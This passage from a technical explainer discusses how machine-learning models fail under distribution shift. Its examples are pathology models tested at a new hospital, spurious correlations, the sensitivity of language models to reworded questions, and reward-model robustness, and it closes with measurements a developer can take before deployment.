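The most informative exception in Miller and colleagues' data comes from pathology. Models learned to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and were then tested on samples from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Among models with 95% accuracy on samples from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

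The bump argument predicts this kind of spread. If the source labels don't determine f at the new inputs, many functions fit the source equally well and differ on the target. Which one a network ends up with then depends on things like its random starting weights. **A wide spread among models with the same source accuracy is therefore a warning that the source does not cover the target.**

Random noise in every pixel also disrupts the linear relationship, and it moves images off the surface near which the training images lie. This looks like the case where the target has a higher dimension than the source and γ is infinite. But leaving the source's support can't be the whole explanation, because fog also makes images unlike the training set, and R² is still 0.990 under fog.

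### Failures that an average hides

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight lines often result from averaging over very different target inputs. They wrote an algorithm that searches the target for coherent groups of inputs on which the relation does not hold. In an example from MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A search like this will find some groups by chance, but a group that matches a recognisable medical condition is less likely to be one of them.

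A spurious correlation is a correlation between a feature and the label that holds in the source but not in the target. Suppose 95% of the grass pictures in the source show cows and 5% show camels. A network that labels every animal on grass a cow is right on 95% of those pictures, but it is nearly always wrong in a target where almost all the animals on grass are camels.

In the theory's terms, camels on grass are a thinly covered part of the target. The transfer exponent can be zero here, with a small constant C, as when 1% of the source lay on the target's surface. A local average in a sensible feature space would eventually classify these camels correctly, because the source contains some examples. A network may still misclassify them if it has learned to rely on the grass and the few exceptions add little to its training loss.

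*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the line can slope downwards. When the training set had many wrong labels and a spurious feature was present, models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The effect appeared when networks fitted the wrong labels exactly, and it disappeared when training stopped earlier. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular benchmarks never change the harmful correlations, which would make the upward lines partly an artefact of the choice of tests. If so, the lines are a poor guide for a developer whose new users' data differ in those correlations.

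### New wordings and other languages

Rewording a question changes the input but not the correct answer, so it is a clean test of covariate shift for language models. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, 99.2% under at least one wording, and 38.2% under every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between the share solved under at least one wording and the share solved under every wording averaged 74.7 percentage points.

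The figure of 38.2% shows that the models are sensitive to wording, but a user who asks each question once will see higher accuracy. For example, a model that answers each wording correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 20 wordings right only 36% of the time.

The relationship between a model's accuracy and its consistency may depend on its size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with the consistency of a model's answers to paraphrased questions. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), while among smaller models the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent (−0.51).

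*MGSM-Pro* (2026) bears more directly on coverage, because the amount of training text varies greatly between languages. When it changed the names and numbers in maths problems, the median model lost 4 to 5 percentage points in Chinese and 12 to 14 in Twi, a language of Ghana with far less written text. Thin coverage would produce this pattern, but the models are presumably also worse at Twi in general, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

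Models that judge other models' answers have the same weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during language model training, on 28 transformations of their inputs. Of seven reward models of one type, the most accurate on the original inputs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. The best model on the original inputs may well not be the best on new ones.

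### Should coverage be measured in feature space?

All the measures of shift in this theory use distances, and for images or text the result depends on the choice of distance. Distances between pixel values can be misleading, so developers usually measure distances between a network's internal features, the list of numbers φ(x) that one of its layers computes from the input x.

There is a good argument for this. Suppose the features keep everything that f depends on, so that f(x) = g(φ(x)) for some smooth function g. Then every earlier theorem can be applied with φ(X) in place of X and g in place of f. The features can also discard variation that doesn't affect the label, such as scanner noise. Distant source examples then become useful, as in the example of projecting inputs onto a sheet. The physics networks give this view some support, since an estimate based on their last layer recovered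 the correct dimension of five.

The argument fails if the features merge inputs that should differ. The expected label among source inputs with features z is

E_P[Y | φ(X) = z] = E_P[f(X) | φ(X) = z]

The right-hand side is an average of f over all source inputs with those features. If f varies among them, the average depends on how common each of them is, and the target has a different mix. **Covariate shift between the original inputs has then become a change in label meaning between the features.**

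In the cows and camels example, suppose the network's features register only the background. Cows appear in 95% of the grass pictures in the source and, say, 50% of those in the target. Both contain plenty of grass, so coverage in feature space looks perfect, yet the error on grass pictures rises from 5% to 50%. The gap in coverage is visible in the original images, where the source has few camels on grass.

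One practical objection is that a network fits its features to the labels of the training examples, so those examples are not a neutral reference for new inputs. Another is that different networks can give different distances. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared a measure of semantic distance with how often pairs of language models fail together. With two sets of features, correlated failure fell clearly as distance grew, in one case from 0.177 to 0.092. With a third set it hardly changed, going from 0.141 to 0.139, so using only that set would have made distance look irrelevant.

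Dimension estimates have a similar problem. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their data have no well-defined dimension, but the usual estimators return a plausible number after a small perturbation of the data.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested whether coverage in feature space predicts accuracy, using 50 versions of a network trained to classify radar images. For each version, it measured the share of shifted inputs whose features lay close to those of training examples. This share was significantly related to accuracy on only one dataset, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.36. On the others, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.26.

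This is evidence against using the share to choose between networks. It is weaker evidence that coverage itself doesn't matter, because all 50 versions faced the same shift. The theory predicts larger errors at poorly covered inputs than at well-covered ones, which a comparison between networks doesn't test. A better experiment would group target inputs by their distance from the training data, measured in features fixed beforehand, and compare the error in each group.

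### When labels change their meaning

The benchmarks described here keep the meanings of the labels fixed by design, so models' failures on them show that a change of inputs alone can seriously hurt performance. The benchmarks don't measure how often label meanings change after deployment, so a good score isn't evidence that the meanings will stay the same.

The simplest bound on the target error separates the two effects, with one term for the change in labels and another for the change in inputs (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 2*), but it is too loose to be useful. The input term is twice the total variation distance, which can be close to its maximum even for an easy shift, as the earlier comparison of distances showed. Tian notes that neither term depends on the set of models under consideration, which is one reason the bound may be loose.

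If some target labels are available, reweighting can separate the error caused by a change in the mix of inputs from the rest of the increase after deployment. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of held-out source inputs and 20% of target inputs. If weighting the source errors by the ratio of target to source density raises the 5% to 8%, the change in mix explains 3 of the 15 additional percentage points. The other 12 come from inputs that the source lacks or from inputs that are labeled differently in the target.

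The earlier check, which uses target labels from well-covered regions, can tell these apart, but only if the developer judges coverage by the original inputs or by features that keep all the information relevant to the label. Otherwise the developer would mistake the network's merging of inputs for a change in the labels.

### What a developer could measure before deployment

Unlabelled inputs from the new users are usually the easiest data to get. One can compare their distances from the training data with those of held-out source inputs. If 1% of held-out source inputs lie beyond some distance and 15% of target inputs do, at least 14% of the target is probably unusual for the model. The result depends on the features used to measure distance, so trying several sets of features is safer, including some from networks that were not trained on this task.

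The model's own signals are less dependable. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 image classifiers. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to a standard level (76%), but above that level the relation was weakly negative. For language models, a common signal is perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed a model through training. The version with the highest accuracy on shifted inputs had some of the worst perplexity on those inputs, although the two measures agreed closely on familiar inputs.

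Disagreement between models is another sign, for the reason that the tumour detectors illustrate. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a way to turn it into an estimate of accuracy:

1. For many pairs of networks, record how often they agree on held-out source inputs and how often they agree on unlabelled target inputs.
2. Fit a line to these pairs of numbers.
3. Apply the same line to the networks' source accuracy to predict their target accuracy.

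This works when accuracy follows a line. With a spurious correlation, the networks tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than they are right and the estimate is too high. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, found that current methods fail in this case but rank models fairly well on groups without a strong spurious correlation.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
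|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | Inputs unlike the source | Merged inputs and changed label meanings |
| Agreement between separately trained models | Inputs for which the source leaves the answer open | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Rewordings and other harmless changes | Sensitivity to the form of the input | Changes that nobody tried |
| Accuracy on a random sample of target labels | Any common failure, including changed label meanings | Failures in small groups |

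A few hundred target labels are more useful than any unlabelled check. With 300 random labels and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, enough to distinguish 10% from 5%. But the sample would contain only about three inputs from a group that makes up 1% of the target. If the model errs on 60% of that group and 5% of everyone else, the overall error is 5.6%, and the sample will almost certainly not reveal the problem. Labelling extra inputs from poorly covered regions would catch such a group if it is unusual in the chosen features. If the features merge it with a common group, only someone who already suspects a problem would know to sample it.

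These measurements describe the target at the time of the test. Later changes in the inputs will show up if the developer keeps recording distances and disagreement. A change in what a label means doesn't alter the inputs, so the developer needs new labels to detect it.
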